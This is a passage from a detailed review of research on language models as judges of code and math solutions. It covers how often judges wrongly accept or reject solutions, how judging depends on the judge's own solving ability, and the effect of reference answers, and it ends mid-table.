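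The audit also reports large effects on an unnamed GPT model, but those figures are not credible as separate measurements. When the correct response comes first, the GPT model's overall score on writing code is exactly 12.48 points above Qwen3-4B's in all twelve conditions, and the gap is always 8.50 points for repairs and 19.03 for unit tests. Two different models would almost never produce such constant gaps. The audit is therefore better evidence that small judges can be easy to steer than that strong judges can be.

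One of its examples shows how much reasoning judging code can require. The problem is to make all the numbers in a list equal to one palindrome, such as 1221, with the smallest total change. The correct program tries only the 1,000 palindromes closest to the list's median, while the other tries all of them and is much slower. Qwen3-4B's reasoning raised the possibility that the best palindrome might not be among the 1,000, and the model chose the slower program.

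It is safe to check only the nearest palindrome on each side of the median, because the total change never falls as the target moves away from the median. When a note credited the correct program, which uses this shortcut, with step-by-step reasoning, the judge switched to that program and praised its efficiency. The new verdict was right, but the judge still hadn't proved that the shortcut was safe. The switch may also have been chance, since the judge's verdicts varied between runs.

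### CriticGPT and human reviewers

A programmer usually needs to know where a bug is, so a critique can be more useful than a bare verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its scores as rewards to train CriticGPT.

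In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name could get past the check, as "/safedir2" would.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on a review and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and secondarily because they were unfamiliar with some of the software libraries. More expert reviewers might have done better.

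Inserted bugs may differ from the mistakes that models make naturally, so the researchers also used ChatGPT answers in which a person had already found a clear problem. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on these natural bugs and over 80% on inserted bugs. Natural bugs that a person has already caught are probably easier for other people to find.

The models also reported far more imaginary or trivial problems than people did, although CriticGPT reported fewer than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments produced reviews that were about as thorough as its own and contained fewer false claims.

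Every program in these two test sets had a known bug, so the results don't show how often CriticGPT would find fault with a correct program.

### Reviewers that reject correct programs

Later studies include correct programs and find that models often reject them. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-Judge for Code Generation and Summarization* that every judge they tested underestimated how often human-written code was correct. In 19% of the wrongful rejections, the judge had misread a statement in the code. In others, it objected to parts of the standard Java library because their definitions weren't shown.

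Farrag tested six models that were current in November 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 1,036 short Python and Java programs. Each model judged one program at a time, either with a verdict alone or with an explanation and a proposed fix for any program it rejected.

| What the model had to give | Buggy programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
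| Verdict only | 1.0% | 10.6% | 94.2% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 0.8% | 16.0% | 91.6% |

Asking for more output made the models stricter. The models' reasoning settings stayed the same under both prompts, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of reasoning before the verdict. When the program really was buggy, 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug, according to model judges, and 93.1% of the fixes passed the tests.

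Many of the apparently wrongful rejections were right. Farrag found faults in 79 programs that had passed their tests and been counted as correct. One of them was meant to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when giving only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix any faults. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that the models had rejected.

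These reviewers look far better than the judges on CodeJudgeBench, partly because they are newer. Their task was also easier, since the programs were short solutions to familiar exercises and many of the bugs had been inserted deliberately. CodeJudgeBench uses contest problems and mistakes that strong models made while trying to solve them.

More capable models also raised fewer false alarms. When required to give explanations and fixes, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and the smaller Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%, measured before the labels were corrected. The range was even wider for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave twelve models correct and buggy designs, one at a time. Farrag reports that the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

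False alarms matter because most submitted code may be correct. If 10% of programs are buggy, about a third of the rejections with explanations would be wrong, even at Farrag's corrected rates.

OpenAI prioritized avoiding false alarms when it built a code reviewer for everyday use, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). OpenAI's programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which suggests that the comments were often useful but doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) said that the reviewer checked every code change proposed within OpenAI, and that it did much better with access to the whole codebase than with only the changed lines. Unlike the judges on CodeJudgeBench, it could also run the code.

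## Does a judge need to be able to solve the problem?

A judge can sometimes assess a solution to a problem it can't solve, but usually much less reliably. Researchers have tested two claims about how judging depends on solving ability. The weaker claim is that models that solve more problems are better judges on average. The stronger claim is that a given model judges worse on the problems it fails to solve.

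Average scores can support the claim that better solvers are better judges, but not the claim that a model judges a particular problem more accurately when it can solve it. If a model solves 60 of 100 problems and gives the right verdict on 60, as few as 20 problems might be in both groups. Better solvers might also be better judges only because they are more capable in general. Testing the second claim requires recording, for each problem, whether the judge found the answer and whether its verdict was right.

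### Do better solvers make better judges?

Tan and colleagues had four models solve the questions in JudgeBench, then compared the results with each model's accuracy at judging the response pairs. The judges used the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells them to write their own answer first.

| Model | Overall, solving | Overall, judging | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Code, solving | Code, judging |
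|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57% | 64.29% | 60.71% | 66.07% | 88.10% | 64.29% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.71% | 56.86% | 67.86% | 69.64% | 66.67% | 50.00% |
| GPT-4o | 54.57% | 56.57% | 58.93% | 75.00% | 73.81% | 59.52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29% | 47.14% | 37.50% | 64.29% | 64.29% | 26.19% |

(The paper gives 63.27% for Llama's solving in mathematics, but no whole number of correct answers out of 56 gives that percentage. It fits the 98 reasoning questions, so the two figures have probably changed places.)

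The models rank in the same order overall as solvers and as judges, which supports the first claim. But there are only four models, and Llama judged just one more pair correctly than GPT-4o. The two rankings also differ within mathematics, where GPT-4o was the third-best solver but the best judge.

The overall percentages for solving and judging are close, but guessing raises a judging score more than a solving score. A model that can't solve a competition problem will rarely guess the answer and almost never guess a working program. A judge that can't tell two solutions apart still gets 25% on JudgeBench if it guesses afresh each time it sees the pair, or 50% if it sticks to its first guess. A judging score of 57% is therefore less impressive than a solving score of 57%.

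One way to compare them is to imagine a judge that always picks the correct solution when it can solve the problem and guesses afresh when it can't. If it solves a share s of the problems, its expected score is s + (1 − s)/4. For GPT-4o, the expected score would be 65.9% overall, about nine points more than it achieved. All four models scored 8 to 11 points below the scores expected on this basis.

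The shortfall comes largely from code, where the four models scored 21 to 47 points below the imaginary judge. A judge that can write a working program still has to trace what two other programs do to tell which one works. In mathematics, a judge with the right answer can usually look for the solution that ends with it. GPT-4o and Gemini did better in mathematics than the imaginary judge, while Claude and Llama did slightly worse. Gemini solved only 21 of the 56 mathematics problems but judged 36 pairs correctly, so it must have recognized some correct solutions that it hadn't found on its own attempt. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot than faults in code.

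*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) compares more models but uses a less informative measure of judging. It tested 17 models on about 3,800 answers to questions in mathematics, code, common sense, symbolic reasoning and simple algorithmic tasks such as counting objects. Fifteen of the models also answered the questions. It reports a linear relationship between solving and judging. Across the 15 models, the published scores for the two have a correlation of about 0.80, or 0.67 without GPT-4, which scored far higher than the others on both.

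Their measure of judging is an F1 score for detecting wrong answers, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected answers that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that are rejected). About 52% of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected half of them at random would score 50.8, and one that rejected every answer would score 68.1. When the prompt included examples of judgments, GPT-4 scored 86.0, but the other 14 models all scored below 68.1. Differences among those 14 may reflect how readily they reject answers as much as how well they find errors.

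The same problem affects the main exception to the trend, a small Microsoft model called Phi-2. It answered 45% of the questions correctly, close to the average, but scored only 25.8 as a judge. Lin and colleagues suggest that its training, which relied heavily on textbook-style material, did little for its ability to critique. Phi-2 may instead have been very lenient, since a judge that rejected 17% of answers at random would score about the same.

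Training can also improve judging separately from solving. Two 13-billion-parameter models trained to write critiques scored 65.3 and 61.1, above GPT-3.5's 59.9. But as the last section described, training a model to solve programming problems can improve its judging more than training it to judge. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but a model's solving ability doesn't determine how well it judges.

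### Comparing results problem by problem

Lin and colleagues also checked whether each model solved, judged and corrected the same questions. Every model gave the right verdict on many questions for which it failed to produce a correct answer. This does not refute the second claim, because a judge that guesses between "correct" and "incorrect" is right about half the time. Many such questions would therefore appear even if the model could judge only what it could solve.

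An earlier paper, *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023), used a finer measure of solving ability. Its benchmark is also called CriticBench but is separate from the later one. Google's PaLM 2 models answered each GSM8K problem 64 times, and the measure was the number of correct answers divided by the number of times the most common wrong answer appeared. A ratio well above 1 means that the model usually solves the problem, and a ratio near 1 means that it gives the right answer about as often as a particular wrong one.

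They also measured how consistent the 64 answers were, regardless of whether they were correct. The models judged solutions more accurately on problems where their own answers were more consistent. On GSM8K, consistent answers were also much more likely to be correct, so this supports the second claim.

Models tend to judge solutions better when they can solve the problem themselves, but there are exceptions. In one example, razors cost $4 for a pack of four, with a second pack free, and the customer also has a $2 coupon. Two packs therefore cost $2, or 25 cents per razor. The largest PaLM 2 model gave the correct answer 0.93 times as often as its most common wrong answer. One of its solutions charged for both packs and arrived at 75 cents. But when the model reviewed this solution, it rejected the answer because the second pack was free.

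The correlation also does not establish the cause. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions and subtler mistakes, which could make the solutions difficult to judge even for someone who knows the answer. Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the problems and solutions the same and changing only whether the judge has a correct answer.

### Giving the judge an answer

Krumdick and colleagues did this with 200 questions, each answered by six models, for 1,200 responses. Three analysts with business or finance training labeled every response, which counted as incorrect if any part was wrong. After removing responses on which the analysts had no clear verdict, the researchers had 1,036 to grade individually, and they also built 604 response pairs.

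Five of the six models then served as judges. They could reason before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five verdicts to reduce noise. The researchers tested each judge with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with a reference that a person had written or corrected. The analysts had labeled whether each judge's own answer was correct, so the researchers could separate the questions it had solved from those it had failed.

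They measured agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of verdicts that agree with the analysts' labels, and pₑ is the share expected if the verdicts were unrelated to the labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A judge that accepts every response has a kappa of 0, however many are correct. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are correct, and a judge accepts 80 and agrees with 90 of the labels. Its expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so its kappa is 0.69.

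In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges and found that plain agreement systematically overstates how well a judge tells good answers from bad ones. Correcting for this is especially important when comparing easy questions with hard ones, because the share of correct responses differs between them.

The table shows kappa for the response pairs.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, own answer | Solved, human reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, own answer | Failed, human reference |
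|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

When the judges compared pairs of responses without a reference, four of the five agreed with the analysts more on questions they had solved themselves than on questions they had failed. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.51 on questions it had solved and 0.28 on those it had failed. Qwen, the exception, judged pairs poorly either way. Four of the five also agreed with the analysts more on questions they had solved when grading single responses, with Yi as the exception. Llama and Phi-4 had the largest gaps on that task. Llama's kappa was 0.62 on questions it had solved and 0.21 on those it had failed,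 while Phi-4's dropped from 0.48 to 0.07, which is barely above chance.

Showing GPT-4o its own answer raised its kappa when judging pairs of responses from 0.51 to 0.78 if the answer was correct, and lowered it from 0.28 to 0.14 if the answer was wrong. If every verdict had picked one of the two responses, a kappa of 0.78 would mean 89% accuracy and 0.14 would mean 57%. The actual accuracies are probably somewhat lower, because the researchers counted contradictory verdicts on a pair as ties.

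The drop to 0.14 may not be real, because the margins of error on the two values for failed questions are about 0.15 and 0.17. The value fell for all five judges, which makes a small harmful effect more plausible, but they judged overlapping sets of pairs, so they aren't independent tests. The benefit of a correct answer is much clearer than the harm of a wrong one.

A human-written reference helped most on the questions that judges had failed to solve. GPT-4o's kappa on these questions rose to 0.80, close to the 0.86 it achieved on questions it had solved. The pairs were the same as before, and GPT-4o could judge most of them once it had a correct answer, which is strong evidence against the alternative explanation that the solutions to hard questions were too difficult to judge.

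### Does reasoning help only when it is right?

This experiment comes close to directly testing whether a judge's reasoning helps only when it is right. A reasoning judge often works out its own answer and then compares the solution with it. Krumdick and colleagues separated these steps by starting with the judge's answer already written and labeled correct or incorrect, then observing what happened when the judge compared the responses with it.

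For pairs, seeing the answer it had written helped the judge only when that answer was right. If writing an answer helped mainly by making the judge think more carefully about the question, seeing a wrong answer should have helped too. A wrong answer could do harm because each pair has one correct and one incorrect response, so a response that matches the judge's wrong answer must be the incorrect one.

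When grading single responses, the judges gained little or nothing from seeing their own answers to questions they had solved, with changes in kappa between −0.08 and +0.06. On questions they had failed, kappa rose slightly for four of the five judges. The claim that reasoning helps only when it is right therefore has good support for comparing two solutions, but not for grading one.

Overall agreement can hide this. When Phi-4 graded single responses, using its own answers as references raised its kappa over all questions from 0.27 to 0.47. Yet its kappa hardly changed on the questions it had solved (0.48 to 0.47) or on those it had failed (0.07 to 0.12). Wrong references probably led Phi-4 to reject most responses to the questions it had failed. Other models had probably failed many of the same questions, so most of these rejections would have been right, even though Phi-4 was still poor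 at picking out the few correct responses.

The experiment differs from ordinary reasoning in a few ways. The judges could reason under all three conditions, including the one without a reference. The prompt also stated that the reference was always correct, but a judge has no such guarantee about an answer it works out during its analysis. Sometimes one of the two responses was the judge's own, and a reference with nearly the same wording could make that response look better, whether it was right or wrong.

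### References that are deliberately wrong

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much the judges relied on a reference by editing the human-written references to reach a different conclusion in the same style. They also tried references from unrelated questions. The next table shows kappa on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so its own answers could serve as another kind of reference.

| Reference | Kappa |
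|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, confirmed correct by people | 0.61 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

A wrong reference cut agreement by more than half compared with no reference, while an unrelated one did not lower it. The judges mostly erred by rejecting correct responses, as they would if they marked any response that didn't match the reference as wrong. The prompt told them to trust the reference, so some of these errors came from following instructions. A prompt that asked the judge to check the reference first might have produced fewer errors.

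The researchers saw GPT-4o overrule a wrong reference several times, but never saw the other judges do so. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted a response that defined them correctly.

The difference between human-written references and GPT-4o's confirmed answers was not statistically significant. The correctness of the reference apparently matters most, regardless of who wrote it. This agrees with Subramanian's later finding that models that write no reasoning can judge about as well as GPT-5.6 when given its answer.

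A good reference can also partly make up for a weaker judge. When grading single responses, the small Qwen model had a kappa of 0.63 when given human references, while GPT-4o had 0.52 using its own answers. GPT-4o still did better on pairs, with 0.64 against Qwen's 0.56.

The judge still has to do more than match text. The researchers replaced it with a program that picks whichever response is most similar to the human reference. The best version, which compared numerical representations of the texts' meaning, reached a kappa of 0.38 on the pairs, while the weakest judge reached 0.50 with the same references.

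### Finance questions, competition problems and logic puzzles

Most of this evidence concerns finance. Of the 200 questions, 160 come from BFF-Bench, a set of business and finance questions that the researchers created with experts. The other 40 are the mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with errors in their reference answers corrected. Finance questions account for 78% of the single responses and 73% of the pairs. None of the questions specifically tests programming.

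Many of the finance questions combine arithmetic with specialist knowledge. One is about how a lease affects a company's 2023 accounts. The company leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. Under the relevant accounting rule, it can spread the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months to December is $7,875. A judge that doesn't know the rule might think the expense is the $3,000 paid in 2023, and checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the mistake.

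Other questions in the labeled data that Krumdick and colleagues released need almost no calculation, such as how a contingent liability differs from a provision. On these questions, a reference supplies a fact that the judge may be unable to work out. In mathematics, a judge can often check a solution using only the problem and the written steps. A judge of mathematics may therefore depend less on knowing the answer than the finance results suggest.

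White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) tested the second claim on material closer to mathematics in *LiveBench*, the regularly updated collection of questions that supplied JudgeBench's mathematics problems. LiveBench scores answers automatically against known solutions instead of using model judges. To see whether judges would be reliable on hard questions, the researchers ran a small experiment on whether a model that struggles to answer a question also struggles to tell if a given answer is correct.

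White and colleagues used problems from the AMC and AIME, two American high-school math competitions, and zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who has which attributes. The results suggested that the answer is yes for both kinds of question, but the researchers call the study preliminary and its results "not definitive". The study adds some support for the second claim outside finance, but much less than the reference experiments do.

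Zebra puzzles also show why the form of a solution matters. In one LiveBench example, three people stand in a line, and each has a different food, nationality and hobby. The person who likes garlic is on the far left. The Thai person is somewhere to the right of the person who likes magic tricks. The Chinese person is between the person who likes cucumber and the person who likes puzzles. The task is to find the Thai person's hobby.

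The Chinese person must be in the middle. Garlic is on the left, so the person who likes cucumber is on the right and the person who likes puzzles is on the left. That puts magic tricks in the middle and the Thai person on the right, which leaves filmmaking as the answer.

A judge that sees only the answer "filmmaking" has to make most of these deductions itself. If the solver had written out the full arrangement, the judge could check it against each clue without having to find it. (A complete check would also have to rule out other arrangements that give a different answer, unless the judge can assume that the puzzle has only one solution.) Judging will therefore depend more on the ability to solve the problem in a test that shows only answers than in one that shows the working.

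## Why does accuracy fall toward chance on problems the judge cannot solve?

A judge often works out its own answer and rejects any solution that reaches a different one. If its own answer is wrong, it rejects correct solutions along with most of the wrong ones, so its verdict is a poor guide to which solutions are correct. This explains a good part of the fall in accuracy on hard problems. The rest seems to come from wrong solutions argued so well that judges accept them, sometimes even on problems the judges can solve.

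### A judge that only compares answers

As an illustration, suppose a judge, simpler than any real one, attempts each problem independently of the solution it is judging and accepts that solution only if the two final answers match. Let p be the chance that it solves the problem, and c the chance that, when it fails, its wrong answer matches the wrong answer it is judging.

The judge accepts a correct solution only when it solves the problem itself, so its true positive rate is p. It accepts a wrong solution only when it fails and reaches the same wrong answer, which has probability (1 − p)c. Its true negative rate is therefore 1 − (1 − p)c, and its balanced accuracy is:

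[1 + p − (1 − p)c]/2

| p | c | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 90% | 95% | 92.5% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 40% |

In the second row, the judge never makes the same mistake as the solver, so it catches every wrong solution. But it also rejects four out of five correct ones. As p approaches zero, the judge rejects nearly every solution, and its balanced accuracy approaches 50%.

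The third row is below chance because the judge accepts 40% of wrong solutions and only 20% of correct ones. Accuracy falls below chance whenever the judge reaches that particular wrong answer more often than the right one, which can't happen if it solves the problem more than half the time. Luo and colleagues' measure of solving ability, described in the last section, compares almost the same two quantities. c probably depends on how similar the judge and solver are. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), for example, better solvers wrongly accepted more solutions from their own model family.

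Showing the judge two solutions at once doesn't help. If it picks the solution whose answer matches its own, and guesses when neither matches, its accuracy equals the balanced accuracy above.

The model predicts that judges will accept fewer correct solutions as problems get harder, but will still reject most wrong ones unless they share the solver's mistakes. With c fixed, raising a judge's solving ability by 10 percentage points should raise its balanced accuracy by at least 5 points. A judge that always solves the problem should never be wrong.

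### Fifteen models as solvers and judges

The most detailed test is in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each solved problems and judged the solutions of all 15 models. Eight of the 12 benchmarks were mathematical, with 2,347 problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The other four contained 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions in ordinary language. None of the 12 benchmarks tested programming.

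Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and its solving ability is the share of attempts that reached the right answer. A problem's difficulty score is that share averaged over all 15 models, so harder problems have lower scores. The judges then assessed eight of each solver's attempts at each problem, four correct and four wrong where possible. They saw one solution at a time and wrote an analysis before each verdict.

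Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The judges accepted fewer correct solutions in the harder groups, but how often they rejected wrong solutions showed no clear trend. This is roughly what the re-solving model predicts when judges and solvers rarely make the same mistake.

To find out why judges rejected correct solutions, the researchers had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, read a sample of GPT-4o's judgments. It checked whether GPT-4o had worked out all or part of its own solution and whether that work contained an error. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such an error.

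In one of these cases, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The problem asks for the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and the contents match if he picks either of the two in the color Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right. GPT-4o correctly counted six possible outcomes and two favorable ones, but then required Bob to return one specific ball. It gave the probability as 1/5, which doesn't follow from its own argument, and rejected the Qwen model's solution.

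The 39.1% figure suggests that many wrongful rejections, but far from all, occur because the judge compares the solution with its own wrong answer. If judges did nothing but compare answers, every wrongful rejection would follow from an error in the judge's own solution. However, GPT-4.1-mini may have missed some errors, and it may have counted others that had no effect on the verdict.

Some of the other rejections may have been justified. As on JudgeBench, a solution counted as correct whenever its final answer was right, but judges were prompted to "identify any mistakes". On hard problems, more of the right answers may come from faulty reasoning or luck.

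### Wrong solutions that hold together

The re-solving model explains less well which wrong solutions judges accept. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. The researchers used only problems on which every solver had produced at least one wrong solution, so the two solvers' errors came from the same problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. Their acceptance rate for correct solutions was already high and rose only slightly as solvers got stronger.

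The re-solving model gives a rejection rate of 17% only if (1 − p)c is 83%. Qwen2.5-72B would then have to reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B 83% of the time, and so solve at most 17% of the problems. Two Qwen models may well share some mistakes, but this much overlap is hard to believe. Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% of the problems with difficulty scores between 0.2 and 0.3, a fairly hard group.

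An example from Zhou and colleagues suggests what happened instead. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose 2, which has probability 1/36, or if both choose odd primes, which has probability 25/36, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added all of them together, including the one with an odd sum, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o stated early on that both numbers had to be odd, which overlooks 2 + 2. Every later step followed correctly from that statement and led to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false statement, confirmed the arithmetic and accepted the solution.

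The researchers take this as evidence that the judge could solve the problem but didn't do so when the solution looked sound. The example is slightly weaker evidence than that, because Llama's solution had already listed the cases and their probabilities, and the judge only had to leave out one case. Even so, the judge followed GPT-4o's argument and missed the gap instead of rejecting the solution for conflicting with an answer of its own.

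A larger check supports this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong solutions for superficial faults, such as self-contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers. Wrong solutions from stronger solvers contained fewer of these faults, so a judge can find less wrong with them just by reading.

Stronger solvers' mistakes are also harder for unit tests to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured how often wrong programs pass the original unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using more thorough tests to identify the wrong programs. The rate rose from 1.5% for programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for those by GPT-4o. Persuasive writing can't affect unit test results, so at least in code, the stronger solvers' errors themselves must be subtler.

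For reward models that output a score, calibration may explain part of the effect. Iyengar tested 19 of them on wrong answers from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When he set the passing score separately for each solver, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did so. The reward models had given the larger model higher scores for right and wrong answers alike. A similar tendency to score strong solvers higher could explain part of the drop from 68% to 17%, but a judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" has no passing score to adjust.

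A later experiment, in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), gives more direct evidence that judges don't simply compare answers. It tested judges on correct mathematical solutions that researchers had edited to contain an error. One kind of edit changed the final answer to a wrong one and adjusted the solution to match. The judge Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of these solutions when the wrong answer was within 1% of the right one, and 26% when it was more than double the right one. Another judge, V4-Flash, accepted 34% and 9%. A judge that had worked out the exact answer would reject near and distant wrong answers equally often, so these judges seem to have relied partly on whether the answer looked about right.

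A judge told to solve the problem again may not do so independently. Zhou (2026) points out in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge that independently re-solves problems can't accept wrong solutions more often than it fails to solve the problems. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the answer accepted wrong solutions far more often than this limit allows. Making the judge commit to its own answer first can fix this, but Gozel (2026) found in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* that the verdicts are then only as good as that answer.

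The model can allow for both kinds of failure if we change it so that the judge re-solves the problem only some of the time and otherwise accepts any solution without an obvious fault. If the judge re-solves one time in five and rejects 85% of wrong solutions when it does, it will reject 17% of the wrong solutions from a solver whose errors are never obvious. To reject 68% of a weaker solver's wrong solutions, it would also need to spot an obvious fault in about 64% of those it only reads. Many other combinations of rates would fit the two figures equally well.

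Accuracy can fall toward chance because the judge tries to solve the problem itself, fails, and rejects nearly every solution. It can also fall because the judge only reads the solutions and accepts nearly all of those from a strong solver.

### When better solving stops helping

In mathematics, the judges' balanced accuracy across all problems rose almost linearly with their solving ability. Zhou and colleagues found a different pattern within individual difficulty levels.

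On mathematics problems of medium difficulty (scores between 0.4 and 0.5), the relationship was still nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems (scores between 0.1 and 0.3), accuracy rose at first and then leveled off at around 65%, even for the best solvers. This is above chance but well below their accuracy on easier problems.

The re-solving model doesn't predict this plateau. On problems with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. Both were about 70% accurate as judges, whereas the re-solving model predicts a gap of at least 10 points. Something other than solving ability must have limited Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a judge. A likely cause is that it accepted coherent wrong solutions, since hard problems leave more room for mistakes that are difficult to see.

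The prediction also fails on the easiest mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, so both should have judged almost perfectly, but their judging accuracy differed by about 10 points. Evidently, a judge that can find the right answer won't necessarily use it.

The difficulty scores are averages over 15 models, so a strong judge can solve many of the problems in the hard group. These results therefore don't quite show how a judge performs on problems it can't solve. Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, described in the last section, separated the questions each judge answered correctly from those it got wrong, but it used mostly finance questions.

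On hard reasoning questions in ordinary language, the judges scored below 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to re-solving on questions with only three or four possible answers. Suppose a judge always answers three-option questions incorrectly, choosing each of the two wrong options equally often. It would reject every correct solution and accept half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Balanced accuracy would be 44% with ten options and close to 50% with open-ended answers, where the judge would rarely make the same mistake as the solver.

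The way the researchers selected hard questions probably contributed to the result. A re-solving judge that guessed among three options would pick the right one a third of the time and have a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%. To score below 50%, it would have to pick the right option less often than that. The hard group consists of questions that the models answered correctly less than 30% of the time on average, so its three-option questions are ones on which they did worse than guessing.

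In one example, the premises state that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth, and the question is whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The expected answer is "Uncertain", because no premise rules out an animal being both a mammal and a reptile. When Qwen2.5-72B judged a solution that gave this answer, it relied on ordinary knowledge and decided the answer should be "No". It called the reasoning mostly correct but rejected the solution because of its final answer. Many models would bring in the same outside knowledge, so they would also get the question wrong and reject the correct solution.

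### Reasoning models and newer judges

The 15 main judges wrote fairly short analyses. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with two Qwen3 models (8 and 32 billion parameters) set to reason at length. These judges also accepted fewer correct solutions on harder problems and had more trouble catching stronger solvers' mistakes.

The only clear change was that the reasoning judges rejected more wrong solutions as problems got easier, which the main judges had not done consistently. The re-solving model predicts this, because a judge that solves the problem more often repeats the solver's mistake less often. We would expect this change if longer reasoning leads judges to solve the problem more often instead of only reading the solution.

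The main trends in mathematics also held for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and when Qwen2.5-72B used two other prompts. One prompt told Qwen2.5-72B to solve the problem first and refer to its own solution, but it still rejected fewer wrong solutions when the solver was stronger.

Studies from 2026 suggest that hard problems still lower judges' accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, reports that general-purpose language models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose 8. It also finds that model-based verifiers tend to err by accepting incorrect solutions.

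The closest test of stronger judges uses proofs instead of final answers. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by language models and had mathematicians decide whether each was valid. The judges also wrote their own proofs, which a separately trained verifier graded. The table shows five of the judges, with balanced accuracies calculated from the two published rates.

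| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy | Score for own doctoral-level proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.4% | 40.0 |
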